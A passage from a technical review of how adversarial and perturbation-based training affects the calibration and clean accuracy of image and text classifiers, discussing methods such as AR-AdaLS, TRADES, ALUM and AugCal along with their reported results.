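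Without an attack, however, adversarial training gave much worse calibration on both datasets. In the other rows, raising the confidence of the adversarially trained ImageNet network reduced its ECE from 9.03% to 0.91%, while lowering confidence increased the ECE. The same was true of the CIFAR-10 network. Both networks must therefore have been mostly underconfident on ordinary images, as one would expect if the lower confidence they learned under attack carried over.

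### Softer labels for easily attacked images

An adversarial search can also help without supplying any training inputs. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used one to find the images on which a network is likely to be overconfident. They measured the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label of each test image, sorted the images by that size, and split them into ten equal groups.

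On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception because its most easily attacked images were fairly well calibrated.

Their training method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial-robustness-based adaptive label smoothing), gives easily attacked images softer labels:

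1. Attack every training image and every image in a held-out labelled set, and record the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
2. Sort each set by this distance and split it into ten groups of equal size.
3. Train on the original, unattacked images for one pass, starting with ordinary hard labels.
4. For each held-out group $r$, compare average confidence with accuracy, and adjust the probability $\tilde p_r$ that the labels of the matching training group give to the correct class:
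$$\tilde p_r \leftarrow \tilde p_r - \alpha\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r)$$
5. Share the remaining probability equally among the other classes, and repeat from step 3.

If a group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, and $\alpha$ is 0.005, each pass lowers the target for the correct class by 0.001. After 100 passes with the same gap, the target would be 0.90. If the group became underconfident, the target would rise again.

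Qin and colleagues could not sort the training images by confidence, because a network's confidence in nearly all of them is close to 100%, but the adversarial attack still separates them.

The next table shows their results on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy beside each ECE.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.2% | 6.1% | 52.0% | 18.2% |
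| Label smoothing | 78.9% | 2.8% | 51.7% | 16.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 79.2% | 4.3% | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| AR-AdaLS, attacks run once beforehand | 79.3% | 2.6% | 52.2% | 14.2% |
| AR-AdaLS, attacks repeated during training | 79.2% | 2.3% | 52.1% | 13.2% |

Accuracy hardly changes, so it cannot explain the better calibration. Most of the gain on clean images comes from softening the labels, even without attacks. To measure what the attacks add, Qin and colleagues ran the same method with a single group, which adjusts all labels equally and needs no attack. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the ECE was 2.65% with one group and 2.27% with ten, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the attacks roughly halved the ECE, from 1.23% to 0.64%, again without a significant change in accuracy.

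The attacks also helped calibration on corrupted images. For a CIFAR-10 network with 91.4% clean accuracy under ordinary training, average ECE on corrupted images was 16.7% with ordinary training, 9.6% with a single group and 6.4% with ten. For an ImageNet network with 77.7% clean accuracy under ordinary training, the figures were 10.7%, 8.0% and 6.9%. Qin and colleagues suggest that easily attacked images are outliers in the training data, so a network that learns to be less confident about them also becomes less confident about other unusual images.

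This is good evidence that adversarial search can locate overconfidence, but it is little evidence about the effect of training on adversarial examples, because the network is never trained on them. Like CAMixup, the method also depends on comparing confidence with accuracy on a held-out set. Ranking images by how much random noise changes the network's predictions would take less compute and might work as well.

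### BERT and samples off the data manifold

In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, directly on generated inputs. BERT's inner layers receive text as lists of numbers, and most possible lists don't correspond to anything a person would write. Researchers call the region of realistic inputs the data manifold. Kong and colleagues generated samples inside and outside this region and trained BERT to respond differently to the two kinds.

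To make a sample on the manifold, the method picks a second training text at random. It then changes the original text's embeddings slightly, in the direction that makes BERT's internal representation of the text more like that of the second. The new sample's label is 90% the original label and 10% the second text's label. This resembles mixup, but it changes the input much less and uses the network's learned representations to choose the direction of the change.

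To make a sample off the manifold, the method takes a step ten times as large in the direction that most increases the loss. This is an adversarial search, but the training target is unusual. The model learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes, as if to say it has no idea. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{on}} + L_{\text{off}}$$

where $L_{\text{on}}$ is the KL divergence between the blended label and the output, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the negative entropy of the output, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely.

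Training on adversarial examples has no single effect on calibration. The effect depends as much on the training target as on how the examples are found, and different targets push confidence in different directions. Given the same adversarial input, ordinary adversarial training trains the model to give the correct label high confidence, virtual adversarial training trains it to repeat its output on the original input, and Kong and colleagues' method trains it to have low confidence.

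The table compares the method with several others, averaging results over six classification tasks built from newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and questions from Yahoo users.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.8% | 9.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 79.8% | 5.0% |
| Label smoothing | 79.9% | 4.7% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 80.0% | 8.9% |
| Mixup | 79.9% | 5.6% |
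| On- and off-manifold samples | 79.8% | 3.5% |

The new method had the lowest ECE of these on all six tasks, and on average it lost almost no accuracy. But the adversarial half of the method may have contributed little to this. When Kong and colleagues tested the two halves separately on two newsgroup tasks, one with 15 categories and one with 20, they got these results:

| Version | Accuracy, 15 categories | ECE, 15 categories | Accuracy, 20 categories | ECE, 20 categories |
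|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.4% | 9.2% | 84.6% | 11.6% |
| Off-manifold samples only | 86.5% | 6.5% | 83.9% | 8.0% |
| On-manifold samples only, same step size | 87.9% | 4.5% | 85.1% | 6.8% |
| On-manifold samples only, best step size | 88.7% | 2.8% | 85.7% | 4.4% |
| Both | 87.4% | 3.7% | 84.5% | 4.4% |

At the same step size, adding adversarial samples to the on-manifold samples lowered ECE. With a larger step, the on-manifold samples alone did as well or better on ECE and gave higher accuracy. This result somewhat overstates their performance, because the step size was the best of four, chosen after seeing the results. Even so, there is no strong reason here to add adversarial samples for texts like those in training.

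Adversarial examples were more useful for texts of a different kind. Kong and colleagues gave film reviews to the 20-category newsgroup classifier, which ought to have low confidence in any answer. They scored each training method from 0 to 100 on how well low confidence identified these reviews. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 22, on-manifold samples 36 to 44 depending on step size, off-manifold samples 55, and both together 64. However, if the adversarial step is too small, the samples stay close to real texts, and the model becomes underconfident on those as well.

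### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues changed what the search looks for. Their method, adversarial calibration training, replaces the loss inside the search with a measure of miscalibration:

$$\gamma^* = \underset{\|\gamma_n\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L_{\text{calibration}}\bigl(\{f_\theta(x_n+\gamma_n)\},\,y\bigr)$$

Training then updates the weights to lower the ordinary log-loss at the perturbed inputs $x_n+\gamma^*_n$. The Brier version uses perturbations that increase the squared difference between confidence and correctness, which can be found separately for each image. The other version uses perturbations that increase ECE. These are harder to find because ECE depends on the whole group of images and a small change in confidence can move an image into another bin, so the search must choose the perturbations and the bins together. Emde and colleagues solve this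 problem approximately, which makes training about 3% slower than ordinary adversarial training.

They judged the results by certified calibration, an upper bound on how badly calibrated a model can become under attack. The bound depends on randomized smoothing, in which the model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results. A theorem gives a radius $R$ for each image. Perturbations shorter than $R$ cannot change the combined prediction or move the confidence outside a range from $l$ to $u$. The guarantee has a small chance of failure because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies.

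From these limits, the worst possible Brier score follows directly. If a prediction is right, the attacker does most harm by moving its confidence to $l$, and if it is wrong, by moving it to $u$:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[c_n(1-l_n)^2 + (1-c_n)\,u_n^2\bigr]$$

where $c_n$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction with confidence 0.8 and limits of 0.7 and 0.9 contributes 0.04 without an attack if it is right, and at most 0.09 with one. If it is wrong, the figures are 0.64 and 0.81.

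The confidences that give the worst Brier score need not give the worst ECE. Suppose a bin holds four predictions, three of them correct, and the attacker can move each confidence anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, a range that lies within the bin. The Brier score is worst when the three correct predictions have confidence 0.65 and the wrong one has 0.85. The average confidence is then 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE is only 0.05. Moving all four confidences to 0.65 raises the ECE to 0.10. Emde and colleagues therefore search numerically for the worst ECE and call the result the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE). The ACCE is an estimate because the search can miss the true maximum, whereas the limit on the Brier score is exact given $l$ and $u$.

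Both figures apply only to one set of labelled images, to perturbations shorter than $R$, and to predictions whose label the theorem guarantees at that radius. A rotated or foggy image can lie far outside the radius, and the figures are not guaranteed to hold for new images from another source.

The next table shows the ACCE on CIFAR-10 for models with near-best certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius, so it is never higher than clean accuracy.

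| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier version | ACCE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% | 10.06% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 52.13% | 47.08% |

A radius of 1.00 lets an attacker change 100 colour values by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for miscalibration lowered the ACCE by 4 to 9 percentage points at the two larger radii but hardly helped at the smaller ones. On ImageNet the effect was only 1% to 2%. Emde and colleagues selected from many fine-tuned versions, which favours their method. However, they found that further ordinary adversarial training could not match it.

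So the target of the search matters when the aim is to withstand attacks on calibration. However, the comparison is only between two kinds of adversarial training. The ACCE describes the worst case, so a lower ACCE does not imply a lower ECE on ordinary images. The remaining limits are also too high to reassure a lender or a doctor.

### Conflicting results on adversarially trained image models

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study in favour of adversarial training. It compares 71 adversarially trained image models from a public leaderboard, each with a standard model of the same architecture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it reports an average ECE of 0.67 for the standard models and 0.19 for the robust ones. Under a gradient-based attack, the figures were 0.68 and 0.27.

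The figures for standard models are hard to believe as ordinary ECE. Qin and colleagues measured 2.5% on CIFAR-10 for a standard network, and Emde and colleagues measured 3.1%. A network that classifies more than nine in ten images correctly with high confidence cannot have an average gap of 67 points between confidence and accuracy. An attack that makes the network confidently wrong on most images should raise its ECE sharply, but the average barely changed. The direction of the result may still be right, but the size of the difference is unreliable.

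Grabinski and colleagues themselves make a narrower claim in the text, which is that robust models are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. They define overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions. A model can improve on this measure while its calibration gets worse, as an invented example shows:

| | Standard model | Robust model |
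|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average confidence when right | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Average confidence overall | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +3 points | −19 points |

The robust model has much lower confidence in its wrong predictions, but its confidence is much further from its accuracy. The adversarially trained networks that Emde and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they had higher ECE and low confidence.

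The paired models also differ in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust models learned from additional data, which can improve calibration by itself, while Grabinski and colleagues trained all the standard models without it. Architecture also strongly influences confidence. Two unusual designs had low confidence with or without adversarial training.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image models on ImageNet and reproduced the earlier result with three pairs of older networks similar to those in Grabinski and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Average ECE was 0.272 for the standard models and 0.088 for the robust ones. Across 11 pairs, most of them newer designs, however, the standard models had lower calibration error (0.0056 against 0.0068) and higher clean accuracy (82% against 74%).

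If adversarial training lowers every model's confidence, whether it improves average calibration can depend on how overconfident the tested models were at the start. Suppose it lowers confidence by 10 points relative to accuracy. A model that starts 12 points overconfident ends up 2 points overconfident, while a model that starts 3 points overconfident ends up 7 points underconfident. In a sample of only the first kind, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 12 points to 2. In a sample with two of the first kind and nine of the second, it rises from 4.6 to 6.1. This would match the results for guard models and ensembles, where methods that lower confidence helped overconfident models and harmed well-calibrated ones.

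Newer designs are a plausible but incomplete explanation for the reversal, because a ResNet-50 pair appears among both the older networks and the 11 pairs. In the broad comparison, the standard ResNet-50 had lower calibration error (0.0021 against 0.0037) and higher accuracy (76% against 64%). The calibration measures also differed. The reproduction used ECE alone, while the broad comparison used the geometric mean of ECE and a related measure, the adaptive calibration error.

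One or two odd models can also skew the average of a sample of three. Emde and colleagues found an ECE of 3.7% for their standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If the standard ResNet-50 in the reproduction had a similar ECE, the other two standard networks must have averaged about 39%, which is extraordinarily high.

The opposite finding, that adversarial training impairs calibration, is not firm either. Hesse and colleagues state it in one place for a broad set of models, but the difference across the 11 pairs has a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, so chance could easily have produced it. Some of the pairs also share a standard model. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error (0.07, p = 0.23).

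Adversarial training does not reliably improve calibration on clean images, but the evidence for it is much stronger on attacked images. Grabinski and colleagues found that standard models under attack could become more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and that robust models were less prone to this. However, when an attack differed from those used in training, robust models' confidence predicted their errors about as poorly as standard models' confidence did.

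### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Some apparent links between robustness and calibration may come from how researchers test robustness. An attack on a text classifier typically tries many small edits and keeps those that lower the model's confidence most, or uses the gradient to predict which edits will. Confidence scores that are extreme enough no longer guide this search.

If a two-class classifier's logits differ by 2, its confidence is 0.88. An edit that reduces the difference to 1.5 lowers the confidence to 0.82, so an attacker can tell that the edit helps. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.01 changes the differences to 200 and 150, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both confidences to exactly 1. The attacker can no longer tell that the edit helps, and the gradient is practically zero. But the division doesn't change the predicted label for any input, so an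 edit that fools the original classifier also fools this one, although it is harder to find.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how extreme miscalibration can make a text classifier look robust by disrupting the attack's search. Recalibrating the model removes most of the apparent gain. A tester can check for this by fitting a temperature before running the attack. The temperature doesn't change the model's predicted labels, so any robustness that disappears was only apparent.

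Hesse and colleagues' image results show how much the choice of attack can matter. A recipe with longer training and heavier augmentation raised the share of accuracy that survived two common gradient attacks from 0.12 to 0.47, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. AutoAttack includes one search that uses ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect, and another that uses no gradients. Hesse and colleagues did not test whether miscalibration caused this difference. The adversarially trained models, by contrast, scored far above standard ones under both tests.

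### Comparing the perturbations with all else equal

None of the studies discussed here directly compares how adversarial and random perturbations affect calibration. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same network on the same data, with the same loss and perturbation size, using random perturbations for one and worst-case perturbations for the other. Miyato and colleagues did this for virtual adversarial training and found that the worst-case direction gave a lower error rate than random directions, but they did not measure calibration.

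Qin and colleagues come fairly close to a direct comparison. They trained the same wide network with mixup and with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which uses attacked images with less confident labels. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 2.49% with ordinary training, 2.37% with the adversarial method and 0.78% with mixup. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 6.11%, 7.95% and 1.69%, and ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 79.2%. The adversarial method slightly reduced clean accuracy, even though Qin and colleagues kept the attacks weak.

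The text results are similar. Mixup gave BERT a lower ECE than virtual adversarial training on all six of Kong and colleagues' tasks, with nearly the same accuracy. Virtual adversarial training improved calibration substantially on only one task, and on three it was about the same as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly worse.

Both comparisons change the training target along with the perturbation. Mixup softens the labels, while virtual adversarial training only trains the model to keep its output stable. The advantage of mixup may therefore come from its labels rather than from how it alters the inputs. On this evidence, a developer who wants better calibration on ordinary inputs has no good reason to run an adversarial search, in which every gradient step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. The search is easier to justify when someone is likely to attack the model,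 or when it is used to find examples that should get softer labels.

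## What happens to task accuracy

Training on perturbed inputs changes a model's answers as well as its confidence, and it can lower accuracy on clean inputs for three reasons. The perturbation may change the correct answer, the model may stop using features that are informative but easy to disturb, or a loss term on confidence may change shared weights in ways that make the model worse at the task. Each cause has a different remedy, so a developer who sees accuracy drop has to identify the cause.

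### When the perturbation changes the correct answer

Suppose a training set contains 90 real reviews of one kind, all correctly labelled "positive", and 10 negative reviews that careless editing has made indistinguishable from them but that keep the label "negative". Log-loss is lowest when the model gives all 100 a 0.9 probability of being positive. The model still classifies every real review correctly, but its confidence is 10 percentage points too low. Its prediction changes only when the bad edits outnumber the real reviews, so a little contamination harms calibration before it harms accuracy.

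Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an extreme case. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the answer. If a classifier gets 8 of 100 images wrong and an attacker can change its answer on 30 of the other 92, its robust error, the sum of the two, is 38%.

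"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes. Each stripe is as wide as the largest allowed perturbation. A classifier that labels every original input correctly has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also 50%, which is lower than the accurate classifier's.

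The perfect classifier loses because the definition keeps an input's old label even after the input has moved into a stripe where the other label is correct, so right answers count as errors. Weaker perturbations mostly solve this. If the perturbation limit were a tenth of a stripe's width, an attacker could move only about 20% of the inputs into the next stripe, and the perfect classifier would win easily.

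Paraphrases don't have a width that developers can measure, so developers filter them instead. But the strictest filter that Pinneri and Louizos tested for their guard models rejected most of the genuine paraphrases.

### When the model gives up fragile features

Robustness and accuracy can still conflict even if every perturbation is too small for a person to notice. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. One robust feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta$ times the label and standard deviation 1.

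With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will make the classifier rely on it. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the sturdy feature from +1 to −1. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier rely on the sturdy feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

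No classifier can escape this. Tsipras and colleagues show that if a classifier's clean accuracy on this task is at least $1-\delta$, and the sturdy feature is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76%. More training data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

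This kind of accuracy loss may not show up in ECE. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature and always reports a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated on clean inputs. Its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.0475, compared with less than 0.002 for a calibrated classifier that uses the weak features.

It is less certain whether real tasks resemble this one. On three image datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than the ordinary ones. One would expect this if the extra data let ordinary training use fragile features that adversarial training rules out.

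### Tuning the consistency weight

A developer can decide how much accuracy to give up. The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, TRADES, minimises

$$L\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $x'$ is the perturbed input and $\beta$ is the consistency weight, which they write as $1/\lambda$. The left term lowers natural error and the right term lowers boundary error. The right term needs no label, and it closely resembles the consistency loss in virtual adversarial training, although TRADES searches harder for the worst perturbation. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

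| Consistency weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

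Zhang and colleagues compared only accuracies, so these figures don't show which weight gives the best calibration. To find that out, a developer would have to try several weights and measure both ECE and clean accuracy on held-out labelled data.

### The same kind of loss can raise accuracy on text

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used a loss of the same form and got the opposite result. Their method, ALUM, perturbs word embeddings, as virtual adversarial training for text does. They applied it mainly during pre-training, when the model learns to fill in missing words in unlabelled text, and then fine-tuned the model on each task as usual.

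With adversarial training, BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.5% to 85.8%. Part of this gain came from extra computation, since each adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one. An ordinary BERT trained for roughly the same total time reached 85.0%, so the perturbations account for the remaining 0.8 points. The gains over this baseline were larger on a second MNLI test set with other kinds of text (1.3 points) and on two reading-comprehension tests (1.2 and 2.4 points in F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer). Accuracy on ANLI rose from 47.8% to 50.1%.

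The results for RoBERTa, a stronger model, are harder to judge. ALUM raised its MNLI accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points, while further ordinary pre-training barely improved it. But Liu and colleagues took the RoBERTa baselines from another paper and measured the gains on the same development sets they used to choose the best version of each model.

Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses, both untested, for why a similar loss helped here but hurt on CIFAR-10. The first is that unlabelled text may ease the conflict between accuracy and robustness, which earlier work had found mostly in training on labelled data. The second is that changes to embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than changes to pixels do.

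A consistency target worked better than a fixed label, especially when the label might be wrong. In pre-training, several words can often fill a gap equally well, but the label counts only the original word as correct. Adversarial training on labels would push the model to predict that word even under the worst perturbation, whereas a consistency loss only trains it to keep the probabilities it already gives to all the candidates.

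### Evidence from 2025

These results all date from 2018 to 2020, and more recent evidence from images appears to contradict them. Across 326 ImageNet models, Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate models also tended to be more robust to attack. They present this as evidence against the hypothesis of Tsipras and colleagues.

Adversarial training still trades clean accuracy for robustness when the architecture stays the same. In the 11 pairs of models where the main difference was adversarial training, the share of accuracy kept under two common attacks rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while clean accuracy fell by 8 points. The correlation across the 326 models does not isolate this effect, because those models also differ in size, design and training data, and improvements in these can raise both accuracy and robustness.

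The same study gives some evidence that unlabelled data helps. Models pretrained with self-supervision, which uses no labels, and then fully fine-tuned were more accurate than ordinary models (84% against 81%) and kept more of that accuracy under attack (0.24 against 0.16). But many of them had also seen much more data, which alone may explain the gains. Their calibration error was slightly higher, possibly by chance.

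The best recent evidence on consistency training with paraphrases comes from the guard models, whose accuracy rose or fell depending on the training target.

### When confidence and the task share weights

Training confidence as a separate task brings a different risk. If one set of weights produces both the answer and the confidence, each update follows the sum of two gradients, $g_{\text{task}} + \mu\, g_{\text{conf}}$, where $\mu$ is the weight of the confidence loss. For a small step of size $s$, the task loss changes by about

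$$-s\bigl(\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \mu\; g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{conf}}\bigr)$$

Training on confidence also helps the task when the confidence and task gradients point in similar directions, but slows or reverses progress on the task when they point in opposing directions. For example, suppose $g_{\text{task}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{conf}} = (-2, 1)$, where $\mu$ is the weight on the confidence gradient and $s$ is the step size. The task loss rises by $s$ at $\mu = 1$ but falls by $0.8s$ at $\mu = 0.1$, which is 20% slower than training on the task alone.

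Blocking the gradient removes the conflict because the confidence predictor's loss then updates only the predictor's own weights. The predictor still uses the model's internal representation of the input, but the model gives exactly the answers it would have given without the predictor. A fully separate predictor has the same advantage and can be added to a finished model. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains an auxiliary model on data from several tasks to calibrate a language model on new ones, without changing the language model's accuracy.

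The drawback of a separate predictor is that it can use only the information the model already represents. With shared weights, the model could learn new features that help predict its mistakes. Chen and colleagues chose shared weights for LM-TOAST because earlier work had found no obvious difference in performance between the two designs. The conflict is therefore possible in principle, but there is little evidence that it reduces accuracy much in practice.

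Neither remedy protects accuracy if the perturbed inputs also enter the task loss, since they then change the answers directly.

### Accuracy and calibration side by side

The next table shows the change in accuracy and calibration for each study. Unless otherwise noted, changes are measured on unperturbed inputs, in percentage points relative to ordinary training, and calibration is measured by ECE, for which a negative change is an improvement. The studies used different models and data, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between rows.

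| Study | Perturbation | Change in accuracy | Change in calibration error | Accuracy reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 (T5, tweets) | Random word edits | +2.3 | +4.2 | Yes |
| Pinneri and Louizos, 2025 (six guard models) | Paraphrases, skew-aware target | +1.6 | −3.1 | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 (BERT, MNLI) | Worst-case changes to embeddings | +0.8 | Not in the main results | Yes |
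| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019 (CIFAR-10) | Blended images with consistency loss | +0.3 | −2.1 (RMS) | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, 2020 (BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100) | Mixup | Higher | +6.9 | Yes |
| Kong and colleagues, 2020 (six text tasks) | On- and off-manifold samples | 0.0 | −5.7 | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues, 2020 (CIFAR-100) | Attacks, used only to soften labels | 0.0 | −3.8 | Yes |
| Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021 (CIFAR-100) | Gaussian noise with consistency loss | −3.0 | −1.6 | Yes |
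| Hesse and colleagues, 2025 (11 ImageNet pairs) | Adversarial examples | −8 | +0.1 (ECE combined with a related measure) | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (CIFAR-10, $\beta = 6$) | Adversarial examples with consistency loss | −10.4 | Not in the main results | Yes |
| Emde and colleagues, 2024 (CIFAR-10, against adversarial training) | Adversarial search for miscalibration | Similar certified accuracy | −4 to −9 in the worst case (ACCE, larger radii) | As certified accuracy |
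| Chen and colleagues, 2023 (LM-TOAST) | Random word edits with consistency loss | "Maintained" | ECE not measured | Plotted, without figures |

Accuracy and calibration can improve together, as with AugMix's blended images, or one can improve while the other worsens, as with random word edits and noise consistency. A developer therefore cannot infer one from the other. Adversarial perturbations of pixels caused the largest losses of accuracy.

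### What "no loss of accuracy" can mean

A study that reports no loss of accuracy may simply have had too few test items to detect one. If two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ each answer $n$ items, drawn independently, the 95% interval for the difference extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}$$

on either side of the measured value. At 90% accuracy and 10,000 items per model, that is plus or minus 0.8 points. With 1,067 items, the sample that gives an opinion poll its familiar margin of 3 points, it is plus or minus 2.5. A study of that size could easily miss a loss of 2 points.

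Most studies test both models on the same items, which allows a more precise comparison. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If only the old model is right on $b$ items and only the new one on $c$ items, the difference is $(c-b)/n$, and the interval extends about

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

on either side.

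Suppose accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.4% on 10,000 items, where only the original model is right on $b = 220$ items and only the retrained model is right on $c = 160$. The paired interval for the loss is 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the drop is probably real. Treating the two tests as independent would give a margin of 0.8 points, which is too wide to detect a 0.6-point drop. If exactly one model is right on 4% of items, a margin of half a point requires about 6,100 shared items, compared with about 27,700 items for each model in independent tests. Pairing has no advantage if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, but a model and its retrained version usually share many mistakes.

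The paired formula requires $b$ and $c$, which can't be recovered from two accuracy figures. For AugMix, a reader can therefore only calculate an interval that treats the tests as independent. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, its gain of 0.3 points has a margin of about 0.6 points for a single network. The interval includes a loss of 0.3 points but excludes a loss of a whole point, which is more useful to report than "no loss".

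Both intervals account only for variation in which items are in the test. Retraining the model with a different random seed also changes its accuracy, so a convincing comparison needs several training runs.

Small differences can also depend on how a study ran its evaluation. For the smaller Granite guard model, accuracy falls by 0.1 points after training in one of Pinneri and Louizos' tables and rises by 0.4 in another. Averages can also hide losses on individual tasks. Kong and colleagues describe their method's accuracy as "competitive" across six tasks taken together, but a model could lose a point on one task and gain it on another.

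### Accuracy also moves ECE

A change in accuracy changes ECE even if every confidence stays the same. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If a model always reports a confidence of 0.95, its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.07. If it always reports 0.80, its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08, so giving more wrong answers improves its calibration.

The guard model results show how to account for changes in accuracy when interpreting ECE. Training raised the smaller Llama Guard model's accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered its ECE by 10.1 points. Because the model was overconfident, higher accuracy at unchanged confidence would explain roughly a third of the improvement in ECE, and the rest must come from changes in confidence. The larger Granite model's accuracy rose by 2.1 points and its ECE rose by 4.3 points. That model ended up underconfident, so its additional correct answers probably widened the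 gap between confidence and accuracy, and they may account for up to about half of the increase in ECE.

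## Combining perturbed training with a calibration loss or temperature scaling

A calibration loss and temperature scaling both use correct answers to adjust confidence directly. If either is sufficient on its own, perturbed inputs add nothing to calibration. Testing this requires four models: one with ordinary training, one trained on perturbed inputs, one with the calibration loss or temperature scaling, and one with both perturbed inputs and that correction. The difference in calibration between the last two is the contribution of the perturbed inputs.

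LM-TOAST made this comparison for ranking but not for calibration, and the guard-model study made it with fitted temperatures that had probably hit a cap. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer test, using models that learn from computer-generated images and then classify real photographs. The generated images come with labels, whereas labelling a single real street scene by hand can take an hour and a half.

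Their method, AugCal, makes two changes to an existing training procedure. It perturbs ("augments") every simulated image, and it adds a calibration loss on those same perturbed images:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\bigl(\text{Aug}(x^S), y^S\bigr) + L_{\text{adapt}}\bigl(x^R, \text{Aug}(x^S)\bigr) + \mu\,L_{\text{calibration}}\bigl(\text{Aug}(x^S), y^S\bigr)$$

Here $x^S$ is a simulated image with label $y^S$, and $x^R$ is a real image without a label. The adaptation loss is whatever loss the existing procedure uses to prepare the model for real images.

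### The bound behind AugCal

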